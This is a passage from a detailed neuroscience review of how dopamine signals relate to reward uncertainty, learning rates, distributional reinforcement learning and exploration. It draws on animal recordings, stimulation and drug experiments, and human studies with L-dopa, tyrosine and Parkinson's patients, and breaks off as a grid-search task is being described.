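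Some neurons outside the dopamine system do seem to signal reward uncertainty. *A neural network for information seeking* used pictures with the same five probabilities and found neurons in the monkey cingulate cortex, striatum and pallidum whose activity changed steadily until the uncertain outcome came. Unlike ordinary reward neurons, they responded much less to a picture that guaranteed juice than to one that might bring it.

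### When a rare reward evokes a larger response

Uncertainty might instead change the size of the prediction-error response. In *Rare Rewards Amplify Dopamine Responses* (2021), Rothenhoefer, Hong and colleagues trained two monkeys to associate two pictures with juice rewards of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 millilitres. After one picture, the three amounts were equally likely. After the other, the monkeys received 0.4 millilitres on 11 trials in 15 and each of the other amounts on 2 in 15. The average reward was 0.4 millilitres for both pictures, so a reward of 0.6 produced the same prediction error of +0.2 after either one.

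Dopamine neurons nevertheless fired a bigger burst for the largest reward, and dipped more deeply for the smallest, after the picture for which those amounts were rare. In 29 of 40 neurons, firing rose more steeply with reward size after that picture. Preference does not explain the difference, because the monkeys valued the two pictures about equally and the neurons responded equally to the pictures themselves. Novelty does not explain it either, because the monkeys received each amount hundreds of times in every session.

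The signal was modest in any one neuron. A computer program could identify the picture from the responses of the 11 most selective neurons to a 0.2 or 0.6 reward, but not from the responses of all 40. This shows that some of the neurons carried information about the picture.

Rothenhoefer and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons are sensitive to the shape of the reward distribution. But making the extreme rewards rare also reduced the spread, from a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.10. Dividing an error of 0.2 by these figures gives 1.2 for the picture with equally likely rewards and 1.9 for the picture with rare extremes, so scaling by spread predicts the same result. The researchers acknowledged that they had not separated the effects of spread and shape, and noted that Kalman TD might provide a suitable framework. That would require λ to reflect the actual variability of the rewards.

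Adding rarer, more extreme rewards would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the second picture also gave 0 and 0.8 on 5% of trials each, and gave 0.4 less often to compensate. Its standard deviation would then match the even picture's, but 0.6 would still be rare. A larger response to 0.6 after the second picture than after the even one would mean that rarity itself matters, whereas equal responses would favour scaling by spread.

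The monkeys also learned faster in blocks where extreme rewards were rare. The experiment cannot show that the larger dopamine responses caused this, because learning was measured in a separate choice task without dopamine recordings. The faster learning could also have occurred because an average is easier to estimate when rewards vary less.

### A learning rate that dopamine does not follow

An agent should learn faster when it suspects that its environment has changed. If dopamine sets how much the striatum changes each value, its signal might reflect the learning rate as well as the prediction error. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) tested this in rats that adjusted their learning rate from trial to trial.

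Each trial began when a rat put its nose into a central port. A tone then signalled a reward of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 microlitres of water, or slightly less for some females. On most trials the water came after an unpredictable delay, but on 15% to 25% it never came. The rat could give up at any time and start a new trial. Trials were grouped into hidden blocks. Low blocks offered only the three smallest amounts, high blocks only the three largest, and mixed blocks all five.

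Rats started the next trial sooner when recent offers had been good. The researchers could therefore use this waiting time to measure how much reward a rat expected from its surroundings. They described the expectation as

V_new = V + gα₀(R − V)

where R is the latest offer on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally, and α₀ is a basic learning rate. The multiplier g depends on the rat's belief B that it is in a mixed block:

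g = 1 / (1 − |change in B|)

For example, an offer of 80 never occurs in a low block, so a rat that thought it was in one has to change its mind. The learning rate doubles if B changes by 0.5, but rises by only about 5% if B changes by 0.05. This rule approximates a full Bayesian calculation of when the last change occurred, with far less computation.

The behaviour of 347 rats fitted the rule. Their waiting times varied more and depended on fewer past offers in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten, as expected if they learned faster early in the block. Neither the error-based Pearce–Hall rule nor a rule that bases the learning rate on the size of the reward predicted these differences, because errors and rewards were similar in size early and late in a mixed block. After errors of the same size, the rats changed their waiting times more when their belief, as estimated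 by the model, had changed more.

In recordings from the accumbens core of 14 rats, the dopamine response to the tone behaved like a prediction error, rising with the offer and falling when earlier offers had been better. An offer of 20 raised dopamine in low blocks, where it was the best available, and lowered it in high blocks, where it was the worst. Although the rats' learning rate changed, the dopamine response to a given error did not differ significantly between early and late trials, whether the error was positive or negative. The response also did not depend on fewer past offers early in the block than late.

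### Which Bayesian proposals does this rule out?

The result weakens the idea that accumbens dopamine carries the whole update, which is the prediction error multiplied by the learning rate. It is also evidence against the idea that dopamine signals the learning rate itself, at least in trained animals. Coddington and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dopamine sets the learning rate, but their mice were new to the task. Mah's rats already knew how the task worked and only had to work out which block they were in.

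In Gershman's Kalman TD, by contrast, dopamine carries δ/λ. Uncertainty about value raises both λ and the learning rate, so the same prediction error δ should evoke a smaller response early in the block, when uncertainty is higher. With the noise variance fixed at 1, λ equals 1/(1 − k), where k is the effective learning rate. The table compares a learning rate of 0.3 early in a block with 0.1 later.

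| Proposed dopamine signal | Response to the same error early in the block |
|---|---|
| Error alone | Same as later |
| Error × learning rate | Three times as large |
| Error divided by λ | 22% smaller |

The experiment could detect a tripled response much more easily than a 22% reduction. The researchers also used a one-tailed test to compare responses to the same error. If the test was only for larger responses early in the block, as seems likely, it could not have detected smaller ones. The lack of a significant difference is therefore strong evidence against multiplication by the learning rate but weak evidence against Kalman TD. The basic version of Kalman TD fails for a different reason. Its learning rate does not depend on the rewards received, so it would not rise after a change of block.

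Comparing the early and late trials cannot show whether dopamine responses are divided by reward variance or otherwise adapt to it. Both sets of trials came from mixed blocks with the same five offers, so the spread of offers stayed the same while the rat's certainty about the block changed.

A comparison between blocks could test whether the dopamine response is divided by the standard deviation or variance of the offers. On the logarithmic scale, an offer of 20 in a low block and an offer of 40 in a mixed block are both one doubling above the block's average. But if all the offers in a block are equally common, their variance on this scale is three times as large in mixed blocks. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the response in the low block about 1.7 times as large as in the mixed block, and dividing by the variance would make it three times as large. The comparison would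 need trials from late in each block, when the rats had settled on what to expect.

Dopamine did reflect beliefs at another point in the trial. Release declined while the rats waited for water, and the water evoked a larger response after a longer delay. Mah and colleagues interpret the difference between the two results as evidence that dopamine reflects uncertainty due to chance, which learning cannot remove, but not uncertainty about which block the rat is in. The delay data do not require this interpretation. As in Starkweather's experiments, a falling expectation of reward is enough to explain the larger response, without a separate uncertainty signal.

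The findings do not establish what changes the learning rate. Mah and colleagues suggest serotonin, because serotonin neurons that project to the accumbens respond to unexpected changes and can affect learning rates in mice. They recorded only in the accumbens core, so dopamine elsewhere in the striatum could still vary with the learning rate.

### Many neurons, many predictions

Distributional reinforcement learning, a method from machine learning, assumes that dopamine neurons have many predictions, whereas the theories so far have assumed that they share one. Some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Each kind trains its own prediction, and together the predictions describe the range of possible rewards.

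Take two neurons that learn about a lever paying 2 or 8 equally often. Each changes its prediction by a fraction of its error, but the optimistic neuron uses 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones, while the pessimistic neuron does the reverse. If both predict 5, a reward of 8 raises the optimist's prediction by 0.9, but a reward of 2 lowers it by only 0.3. The prediction therefore drifts upwards until the two pulls balance:

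0.3 × (8 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2), so V = 6.5

By the same reasoning, the pessimist's prediction settles at 3.5. A reward of 5 then produces an error of −1.5 for the optimist and +1.5 for the pessimist. A neuron's reversal point is the reward at which its response changes from a dip to a burst.

| Lever | Average reward | Pessimist's prediction | Optimist's prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
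| 2 or 8 equally often | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 8 on 90% of presses, otherwise 2 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

Two neurons can distinguish the lever that always gives 5 from the one that gives 2 or 8, which a single average cannot do. With more neurons, the brain could recover more of the distribution's shape.

Will Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 on recordings of mouse dopamine neurons. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists four findings from that study. The neurons differed in their reversal points and in how strongly they weighted positive and negative errors. Neurons that favoured positive errors tended to have higher reversal points, as in the example. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from these differences. The link between weighting and reversal point is the most telling result, since unrelated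 variation among neurons would not produce it.

Distributional learning relies on the unequal coding of errors, which Niv and colleagues treated as a distortion that the brain has to correct before learning. If a brain learned from errors with the negative ones shrunk to a sixth, its prediction for the lever paying 2 or 8 would settle at 7.1 instead of 5. For distributional learning to work, these biases must vary enough across neurons for pessimistic neurons to balance optimistic ones. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding* suggests that the biases come from the way neurons scale rewards to fit their limited firing range, so differences in scaling between neurons would produce the required variety.

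Rothenhoefer and colleagues also found that reversal points in their monkeys were more widely spread for the picture with three equally common rewards than for the one with rare extremes, as the theory predicts. But rare rewards still evoked larger responses after the researchers corrected for these differences in reversal points. A mix of optimistic and pessimistic neurons therefore does not account for the scaling of responses within single neurons.

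Signs of the same code appear outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* used two sets of pictures for the same values, because a neuron that seems optimistic may simply prefer the picture that predicts a large reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, neurons' reversal points with the two sets had a correlation of 0.41. Optimism also tended to increase towards the front of the region.

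Adam Lowet and colleagues (2025) looked for the learned predictions in the striatum. They gave mice odours that predicted rewards with the same average but different variances, and found that striatal activity encoded the variance as well as the average, regardless of which odour signalled it. After the researchers destroyed dopamine inputs, the code for the distribution became disordered, but the code for the average survived. D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. This division broadly resembles the one in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, where the two pathways jointly learn the average and the spread.

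### When the reward will come, and how large it will be

Neurons can also differ in how steeply they discount the future. Suppose one neuron discounts by γ = 0.9 per second and another by γ = 0.5. For a reward of 1 in two seconds, the first gives 0.81 and the second 0.25. An immediate reward of 0.81 gives 0.81 in both. A large, late reward and a small, early one can therefore produce the same response in one neuron, but the responses of both neurons together distinguish them.

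Two papers published in *Nature* in 2025 found this variety in mice. Paul Masset and colleagues showed that individual dopamine neurons discounted rewards at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task was correlated with its rate in another, which suggests the rate is a property of the cell and not just of the task. The differences also helped explain why activity ramps up more in some neurons than in others as a reward approaches.

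Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined discounting with differences in sensitivity to reward size. They used less than half a second of neural activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely to come and when. The predicted times were related to when the mice began to behave as if they expected the reward, so the mice may have used similar information. The reconstruction alone would not show this, because a program can extract information from neurons that the rest of the brain doesn't use.

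Differences in discounting help represent uncertainty when the animal faces several possible delays, because the pattern across neurons can then preserve information that a single discounted average loses. The differences do not represent uncertainty by themselves, since the two neurons also respond differently to a guaranteed reward in two seconds.

### A spread of outcomes is not ignorance of their average

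The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions, like the spread that the two striatal pathways could store, measures how much rewards vary, not how uncertain the animal is about their average. The animal therefore cannot use this gap to decide what is worth exploring.

The gap can even grow as the animal learns about a lever. Suppose both neurons start with a prediction of 5 for a new lever, so the gap is zero when the animal knows least. After the first press, the gap is 0.6 whether the reward is 2 or 8, and with experience it grows towards 3. An animal that used the gap as an uncertainty bonus would give the lever no bonus when it was new and a large one once it knew the lever thoroughly. The brain could avoid this by starting the neurons with widely spread predictions, or by combining the gap with a count of past choices, but the distributional learning rule does neither.

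Schultz and colleagues make the same distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. The evidence for uncertainty signals in dopamine comes almost entirely from experiments on risk. Fiorillo's monkeys saw each picture 100 to 200 times a day for about five weeks, and Rothenhoefer's had more than 2,500 trials before the recordings began. The 2003 paper argued that the ramp might still encourage useful learning, because an animal in the wild cannot assume that an unpredictable reward is due to chance and may be missing a cue that predicts it better. This could explain why risk might attract an animal's attention, but a risk signal would not help the animal tell a lever worth investigating from one it already understands.

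Medical Xpress' *Researchers find that rare rewards amplify dopamine responses during learning* (2021) reports that William Stauffer's group, which ran the rare-reward experiment, planned to study choices with unknown probabilities. Recordings in such a task could compare responses to a familiar picture and a less familiar one with the same estimated average and spread of rewards. A signal of the monkey's ignorance about the rewards should be larger for the less familiar picture and shrink with experience. The dopamine response to novelty also shrinks with experience, so to tell the two apart, the experimenter would then have to change the rewards for the familiar picture. Once the monkey noticed the change, a signal of ignorance should return, even though the picture was no longer new.

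## Interventions in animals: what changes when dopamine is changed

Changing dopamine tests whether learning or choice depends on it. Recordings alone can't show this, because a dopamine signal can match a theory's predictions closely even if nothing downstream uses it. But experimenters see only what the animal does. A rat that starts pressing the worse lever under a drug may have learned the wrong values, may have learned the right values but be choosing more erratically, or may no longer want the food enough to care which lever it presses.

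Timing can separate some of dopamine's effects. If researchers stimulate dopamine neurons at one moment in training and test the animal a day later without stimulation, any passing effect on its energy or appetite has worn off, and what remains is learning. Timing can't separate these effects when a drug or mutation acts throughout the experiment, so researchers have to rely on a model fitted to the animal's choices.

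### An artificial error at an expected reward

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used a blocking experiment. Rats spent about two weeks learning to visit a port for sugar water during a 30-second sound. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Because the sound already predicted the sugar water, the rats should have learned little about the lamp. In the experimental group, one second of laser pulses at each delivery activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, to imitate the burst that a surprising reward evokes. One control group received the same stimulation between trials. Another received the laser pulses with the sugar water but lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets the laser activate the neurons.

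A day later the rats saw the lamp without sugar water or the laser. On the first of three test trials, the experimental group spent more time in the port than either control group. Averaged over all three trials, the difference just missed statistical significance, perhaps because the rats were already learning that the lamp no longer signaled sugar water.

An artificial burst of dopamine should also offset the negative prediction error when an expected reward is omitted. Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing and stimulated the dopamine neurons when it was due. The stimulated rats kept visiting the port where it had been delivered more than controls did. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port sooner than controls after either change, but they stayed longer only if the reward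 had been omitted altogether. Some of the stimulation's effect during the plain-water session may therefore have been on immediate behaviour rather than lasting learning.

### A better reward, or a better-than-expected one?

The stimulation might have worked by making the sugar water more enjoyable. A better reward would produce a real prediction error somewhere in the brain, and the rats would learn about the lamp even if dopamine were not itself the error. To check this, Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats did not prefer that flavour afterwards. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, report that a newer study also separated the two explanations and confirmed that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, not simply by changing how much the animal values the reward.

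What animals learn from the error is less clear. In TD learning, the error adds value to the cue. But a rat might go to the port when the lamp flashes because the lamp has gained value or because the rat has learned that sugar water comes next, and the time it spends in the port doesn't show which. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that tried to separate these explanations. When researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, the rats associated the cues with whatever followed, without the cues themselves gaining value. This happened whether the cues were followed by a reward or by another cue with no value of its own.

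This is compatible with Steinberg's data but doesn't fit easily with the circuit that Gershman and Uchida propose, in which dopamine adjusts only the weights that turn beliefs into value. It fits better with Dudhabhate and Costa's suggestion that dopamine helps build the animal's model of the task.

### A circuit that subtracts

If dopamine neurons signal a TD error, some part of the brain has to compare value at one moment with value at the next. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this comparison between the D1 neurons of the lateral nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons that project there. They stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice with seven patterns of light, including steady trains and ramps, and measured the dopamine response.

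Suppose D1 activity represents value, and a steady train of light raises it from 0 to 1 for a few seconds. The TD error, with no actual reward, is γV(next) − V(now):

| Moment | Error if γ = 1 | Error if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Just as the train starts | +1 | +0.9 |
| While it continues | 0 | −0.1 |
| Just as it stops | −1 | −1 |

Dopamine matched the right-hand column. It jumped when the train began, settled slightly below baseline while the train continued, and dipped when the train ended. The plateau was lower for stronger trains. A pure rate-of-change signal (the γ = 1 column) would have returned to baseline during the train, and a model restricted to γ = 1 predicted the data substantially worse.

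The initial burst was unexpected because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the D1 neurons also silence other inhibitory cells, which briefly frees the dopamine neurons to fire before slower inhibition takes over. Because the excitation reflects the present and the inhibition reflects a moment ago, their combined effect amounts to a subtraction. The balance between the two would also set the discount factor, γ, and relatively stronger inhibition would make the animal discount the future more steeply. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the dopamine neurons' firing. That is close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues had found in mice waiting for rewards, but far from the value of about 0.9 in Sousa and colleagues' work.

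Learning then only has to give the D1 neurons a value. In another experiment, an odour preceded stimulation of dopamine nerve endings in the same region on 75% of trials, with no natural reward. Over days of training, the D1 neurons came to respond more to that odour, while the D2 neurons did not. The dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour and a dip when the stimulation did not come, both about 5% of the size of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

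Campbell and colleagues also tested the region's role with real rewards. When they silenced the lateral accumbens with a drug, an odour that predicted water evoked less dopamine activity and the predicted water evoked much more, as if the mice had stopped expecting it. Responses to unpredicted water did not change. Responses to new odours did not change either, which suggests that value and novelty reach dopamine neurons by different routes. Models that treat novelty as a separate input, such as that of Wang and colleagues, need separate routes of this kind.

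*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports interviews with two outside scientists who had reservations. Kauê Costa noted that the odour training had changed only the mice's facial movements, and that a change in their choices would make the case stronger. Vijay Namboodiri said the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. The experiments are strong evidence that this circuit can compute a TD error, but they do not show how much of ordinary learning depends on it.

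### Dopamine acts on behaviour directly too

Researchers often use an animal's anticipatory behaviour to measure the value it has learned. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, combined data analysis with modelling and concluded that this measure is unreliable, because dopamine does not affect behaviour only by changing values. Their results fit a model in which the prediction error drives responding directly, as well as changing value and so affecting later responses.

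Earlier stimulation experiments supported the same conclusion. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior* found that exciting dopamine neurons made mice start approaching a lever sooner. A reflex would not explain this, because the effect faded as the time between reinforcements increased.

Such a direct effect makes Steinberg's next-day tests more valuable than the sessions with stimulation. It also makes exploration harder to interpret, because an animal that approaches whatever is in front of it when dopamine rises will sample more options whether or not it is seeking information.

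### Mice that overpay for food

Beeler and colleagues (2010) studied mice with raised tonic dopamine. These mice made too little of the transporter protein that removes dopamine from the space around cells, so they cleared it unusually slowly. They earned all their food in their home cages by pressing two levers. At any time, one lever required 20 presses per pellet. The other required 40 on the first day and 20 more each day after that, up to 200. The levers swapped requirements every 20 to 40 minutes.

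Normal mice favoured the lever that required fewer presses per pellet and moved to the other one after the requirements were swapped. The mice with extra dopamine reacted to each swap just as fast but then pressed both levers about equally. In a reinforcement learning model fitted to the choices, the learning rate was almost identical in the two groups (0.042 and 0.044), but β, which sets how strongly learned values influence choices, was 39.9 in normal mice and 26.1 in mice with extra dopamine. A lever that requires 20 presses per pellet yields 0.05 pellets per press, and one that requires 100 yields 0.01. If nothing else influenced them, mice that knew those values would press the 20-press lever 83% of the time with the higher β and 74% with the lower one.

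The mice with extra dopamine were still sensitive to effort, but they made less use of recent rewards to track how much effort each lever required. When the same lever required little effort throughout, the two groups behaved alike. This is evidence against a motivational explanation, in which extra dopamine makes mice indifferent to effort.

This result surprised the researchers. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* describes one influential view, that dopamine scales the impact of learned reward, so more dopamine should have tied choices more closely to reward. The gain model of Humphries and colleagues also predicts the opposite of what the mice did.

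### Rats that leave a winning lever

Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, found that blocking dopamine made rats' choices less consistent. If dopamine's effects ran in one direction, blocking it should have made their choices more consistent. The 23 rats chose among three levers, one of which gave a reward more often than the others, and the best lever changed from block to block. Before some sessions, the rats received flupenthixol, which blocks both D1 and D2 receptors.

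The drug made rats more likely to leave the best lever immediately after it had delivered a reward, but did not significantly change how often they switched after an unrewarded choice. The effect lasted into the final trials of each block, when even a slow learner should have caught up, which suggests that the drug made choices more erratic rather than slowing learning. In the fitted model, β fell at the two higher doses and the learning rate did not change. Cinotti and colleagues also tried a model with an uncertainty bonus, and again only random exploration changed. They acknowledge that their task was poorly suited to detecting directed exploration because the rats never encountered a new option.

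Extra dopamine lowered β in mice, and reduced dopamine action lowered it in rats. Both could be true if choices are most consistent at an intermediate level of dopamine, but each experiment changed dopamine in only one direction, and the two used different species and tasks.

### How a weaker reward can look like exploration

A fall in β doesn't prove that dopamine acts on choice, because a change in learning can produce the same result. Cinotti and colleagues show this with a derivation that applies to any experiment of this kind. Suppose a drug halves the effective size of each reward before the brain subtracts what it expected. If values start at zero, every learned value will then be half its normal size. Softmax multiplies values by β, so halving the values changes choices exactly as halving β would. A researcher who fits the model using the real rewards will find a normal learning rate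 and a lower β, and will report more random exploration.

The equivalence depends on where the drug acts. The table adds a case in which the brain computes the error correctly and the drug then halves it if it is positive. The learning rate is 0.5, β is 4 and a reward is worth 1.

| | Normal | Reward halved | Positive errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after one reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
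| After two rewards | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| After two rewards and a failure | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Long-run average, lever paying on 80% of presses | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Long-run average, lever paying on 20% of presses | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Chance of choosing the better lever, from those averages | 92% | 77% | 90% |

Halving the reward makes the animal permanently less consistent. Halving positive prediction errors makes it pessimistic but hardly changes its preference between the levers, because their values stay almost as far apart. Only the halved reward produces the lasting fall in performance that Cinotti and colleagues saw, so their result is evidence against a drug that merely slows learning from positive errors. The result doesn't distinguish noisier choices from weaker rewards. It also doesn't rule out a change in motivation, since a less hungry rat might value every pellet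 half as much and would then show the same fall in β.

Giving the drug only after training would help show whether it weakens rewards or lowers the gain on choice. If it weakens rewards, the rat should choose normally at first, using the values it learned before, and become erratic as new, smaller values replace them. If it lowers the gain, the rat's choices should be more erratic from the first trials on the drug. Testing the predictions in the table of theories requires this kind of experiment, because they assume that dopamine changes only at the time of choice.

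### A bias in learning

Tonic dopamine might also alter choices by making animals systematically optimistic or pessimistic. In *Tonic Dopamine and Biases in Value Learning*, Romero-Pinto and Uchida (2025) link tonic dopamine to biased value learning, using a model with opposing circuits and recent findings on how connections change.

This kind of bias can look like more random exploration when rewards are frequent and less when they are rare. Suppose higher tonic dopamine doubles the weight of positive errors. The animal then values a lever rewarded on 90% of presses at 0.95 and one rewarded on 70% at 0.82. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, and with β = 10 the animal picks the better lever 78% of the time instead of 88%. For levers rewarded on 30% and 10% of presses, the same bias widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, and the animal picks the better one 94% of the time. A researcher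 who tested only one of these pairs would mistake the bias for a change in random exploration.

The results from Beeler's mice don't fit this explanation well. Both levers rewarded only a small share of presses, so an optimistic bias should have strengthened the mice's preference for the lever that needed fewer presses per reward. A change in gain is still the simpler explanation of that experiment. Comparing options with high and low reward rates within one experiment would be an easy check, but none of these three studies did so.

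### Monkeys and new pictures

In *Dopamine Modulates Novelty Seeking Behavior During Decision Making*, Costa, Tran and colleagues (2014) had monkeys choose among pictures with different chances of a reward. They occasionally replaced a familiar picture with a new one, which gave the monkeys a reason to explore. Before some sessions, the monkeys received GBR-12909, which raises dopamine by blocking the dopamine transporter. According to Pacific Standard's *Dopamine Might Be Behind Impulsive Behavior*, three monkeys took part, and they chose the new picture about 60% of the time with the drug and 55% with saline.

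In the fitted model, this came from the value the monkeys assigned to a new picture before they had tried it, which the drug roughly doubled. The drug did not change how fast they learned which pictures led to reward or how consistently they chose the better ones (β). The bonus theory predicts this pattern and the gain theory does not. The result also avoids the problem with weaker rewards, at least in part, because a drug that simply inflated every reward should have raised β.

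The drug blocks the same protein that Beeler's mice made too little of, yet β fell in the mice and stayed the same in the monkeys. The mutation lasts a lifetime, so the brain may adapt to it, whereas an injection lasts only hours. The tasks also differed in that Beeler's mice had no new options, so a novelty bonus could not have affected their choices.

The effect in the monkeys was small, and the task did not separate novelty from uncertainty. A new picture's higher starting value fades after the monkey has tried the picture a few times, whether that value reflects a liking for new things, optimism about unknown ones or an interest in information. Lowering dopamine does not necessarily have the reverse effect. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports more directed exploration in people with depleted dopamine. One possible reason is that weaker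 rewards would lower the values of familiar options but not the starting value of new ones, so the new ones would look better by comparison.

### Hunger and the tail of the striatum

All three of these experiments changed dopamine throughout the brain. If dopamine has different effects in different regions, the experiments measured a mixture of them. Hungry animals explore more and take more risks, and Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger Modulates Exploration through Suppression of Dopamine Signaling in the Tail of the Striatum*, attribute the effect of hunger on exploration to reduced dopamine signalling in a single region, the tail of the striatum.

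Less dopamine in the tail of the striatum can therefore mean more exploration. The tail responds to threats, and *Dopamine in the Tail of the Striatum Facilitates Avoidance in Threat–reward Conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine there promotes avoidance when an animal has to weigh danger against reward. A hungry mouse with less of this signal may approach an unfamiliar object because it is less cautious. Under the bonus theory, the mouse would seem to value uncertainty more, when it had only stopped avoiding it. A drug that raised dopamine everywhere could make new options more attractive through one part of the striatum and more frightening through another, and the animal's choices would show only the net effect.

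## Drugs, Parkinson's disease and genes: dopamine and exploration in people

Beeler's mice and Cinotti's rats chose among levers they already knew, so those experiments could detect changes in random exploration more easily than in directed exploration. People can play games designed to measure both kinds of exploration. Researchers can compare people on different drugs, patients on and off medication, or people who carry different versions of a gene.

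### L-dopa and four drifting payoffs

In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Karima Chakroun and colleagues (2020) tested 31 healthy young men on three days, a week apart. Each man took L-dopa (which the brain converts into dopamine) on one day, haloperidol (which blocks D2 receptors) on another, and a placebo on the third. Each day, he made 300 choices among four coloured squares in a brain scanner. The average payoff of each square drifted up and down, so a square he had ignored for a while could have become the best. The researchers expected L-dopa to increase both directed and random exploration, and haloperidol to reduce both.

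They used a Kalman filter to estimate the average payoff μ that a man expected from each square and the standard deviation σ of that estimate. The probability of choosing square i was then

P(i) ∝ exp(β[μ(i) + θσ(i) + ρL(i)])

As in the earlier models, β sets how closely choices follow the scores and θ is the size of the uncertainty bonus. L is 1 for the square a man chose last time and 0 for the others, so ρ measures perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its value. Without this term, perseveration could look like a dislike of uncertainty, because the square he keeps choosing is also the one he knows best.

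For one man on placebo, the estimates were β = 0.29, θ = 1.34 and ρ = 4.11. In this task, σ is about 4 for a square that someone keeps choosing and rises to about 10 if they don't choose it for 15 trials. Suppose this man expects 60 points from the square he has been choosing and 55 from a neglected one, and ignores the other two. He would choose the familiar square 58% of the time, or 81% if θ were halved.

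L-dopa lowered θ but did not detectably change β or ρ. The share of choices that the researchers classed as directed exploration was 2.8 percentage points lower on L-dopa than on placebo. The drug had no detectable effect on how much money the men won or how often they switched squares.

Haloperidol had no detectable effect on choices. This doesn't show that lowering dopamine has no effect on exploration, because a small dose may not lower dopamine signalling. Dopamine neurons have their own D2 receptors, which restrain dopamine release, and a low dose of haloperidol can increase release by blocking them.

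The brain scans did not explain the effect of L-dopa. Exploratory choices came with more activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, but neither drug changed this pattern. Chakroun and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis of activity that rose with the total uncertainty across the four squares. L-dopa weakened this relationship in the insula and the anterior cingulate, although only one spot in the left insula remained significant after correction for testing the whole brain.

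The journal's reviewers objected that an uncertainty bonus depends on how uncertain one square is relative to the others, not on total uncertainty. The researchers responded by adding a term for total uncertainty to the choice model, but the model then predicted choices slightly less well. The scans therefore suggest that L-dopa affects how the brain tracks uncertainty, but they don't connect that change to the smaller bonus.

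### The same choices, two answers

The same research group later ran a larger study with a similar task. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026) gave 63 men and women a placebo in one session and 2 grams of tyrosine in another. Tyrosine is a food supplement that the body uses to make dopamine and noradrenaline. Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their prediction that tyrosine would reduce directed exploration.

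In the planned model, the estimated change in θ on tyrosine was close to zero, with plausible values from −0.45 to +0.34. Instead, β rose. People on tyrosine chose the best option slightly more often and switched less.

The researchers then tried an unplanned model, in which perseveration depends on a longer history of choices instead of only the last one, and it fitted better. Tyrosine still raised β in this model, but it also reduced directed exploration and perseveration. The second result agrees with the L-dopa experiment, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction because the researchers chose the model after seeing the data.

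### Patients searching a grid

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine neurons, and L-dopa is a standard treatment. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, Björn Meder and colleagues (2026) studied 68 patients (66 according to the paper's methods section) who regularly took L-dopa. Half, chosen at random, did the task after a dose, and the other half did it just before their next one. A control group of 35 people of similar age had damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

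Each round began with one tile's reward showing on an 8 × 8 grid. Participants had 25 clicks, and could use each one to open a new tile or to click an open tile again for nearly the same reward. Good tiles clustered together, so a high reward was a reason to look nearby. Rewards stayed on display, so participants didn't have to remember them.

| | Off medication | On medication | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
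| Share of clicks on tiles already opened | 3% | 16% | 26% |
| People who ever clicked an open tile again | 65% | 88% | 94% |

Patients off medication also earned much less, and their rewards barely improved during a round. The other two groups searched close by after a high reward and farther away after a low one, but patients off medication moved about the same distance whatever the reward.

Too much opening of new tiles could have several causes. A patient might choose at random, find unknown tiles unusually attractive, or fail to see that a good tile predicts good neighbours. Meder and colleagues separated these possibilities with a Gaussian-process model, which has one parameter for each. The first, λ, measures generalisation. The model assumes that the rewards of two tiles a distance d apart have a correlation of

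exp(−d² / 2λ²)

The grids were built with λ = 1, so adjacent tiles had a correlation of 0.61. Someone with λ = 0.5 would treat that correlation as only 0.14 and learn little about one tile from its neighbor. The second parameter, θ, sets the uncertainty bonus in each tile's UCB score. The third, the softmax temperature τ = 1/β, measures random exploration.

The table shows the scores after a single tile has given a reward 1 unit higher than expected, assuming an unexplored tile starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

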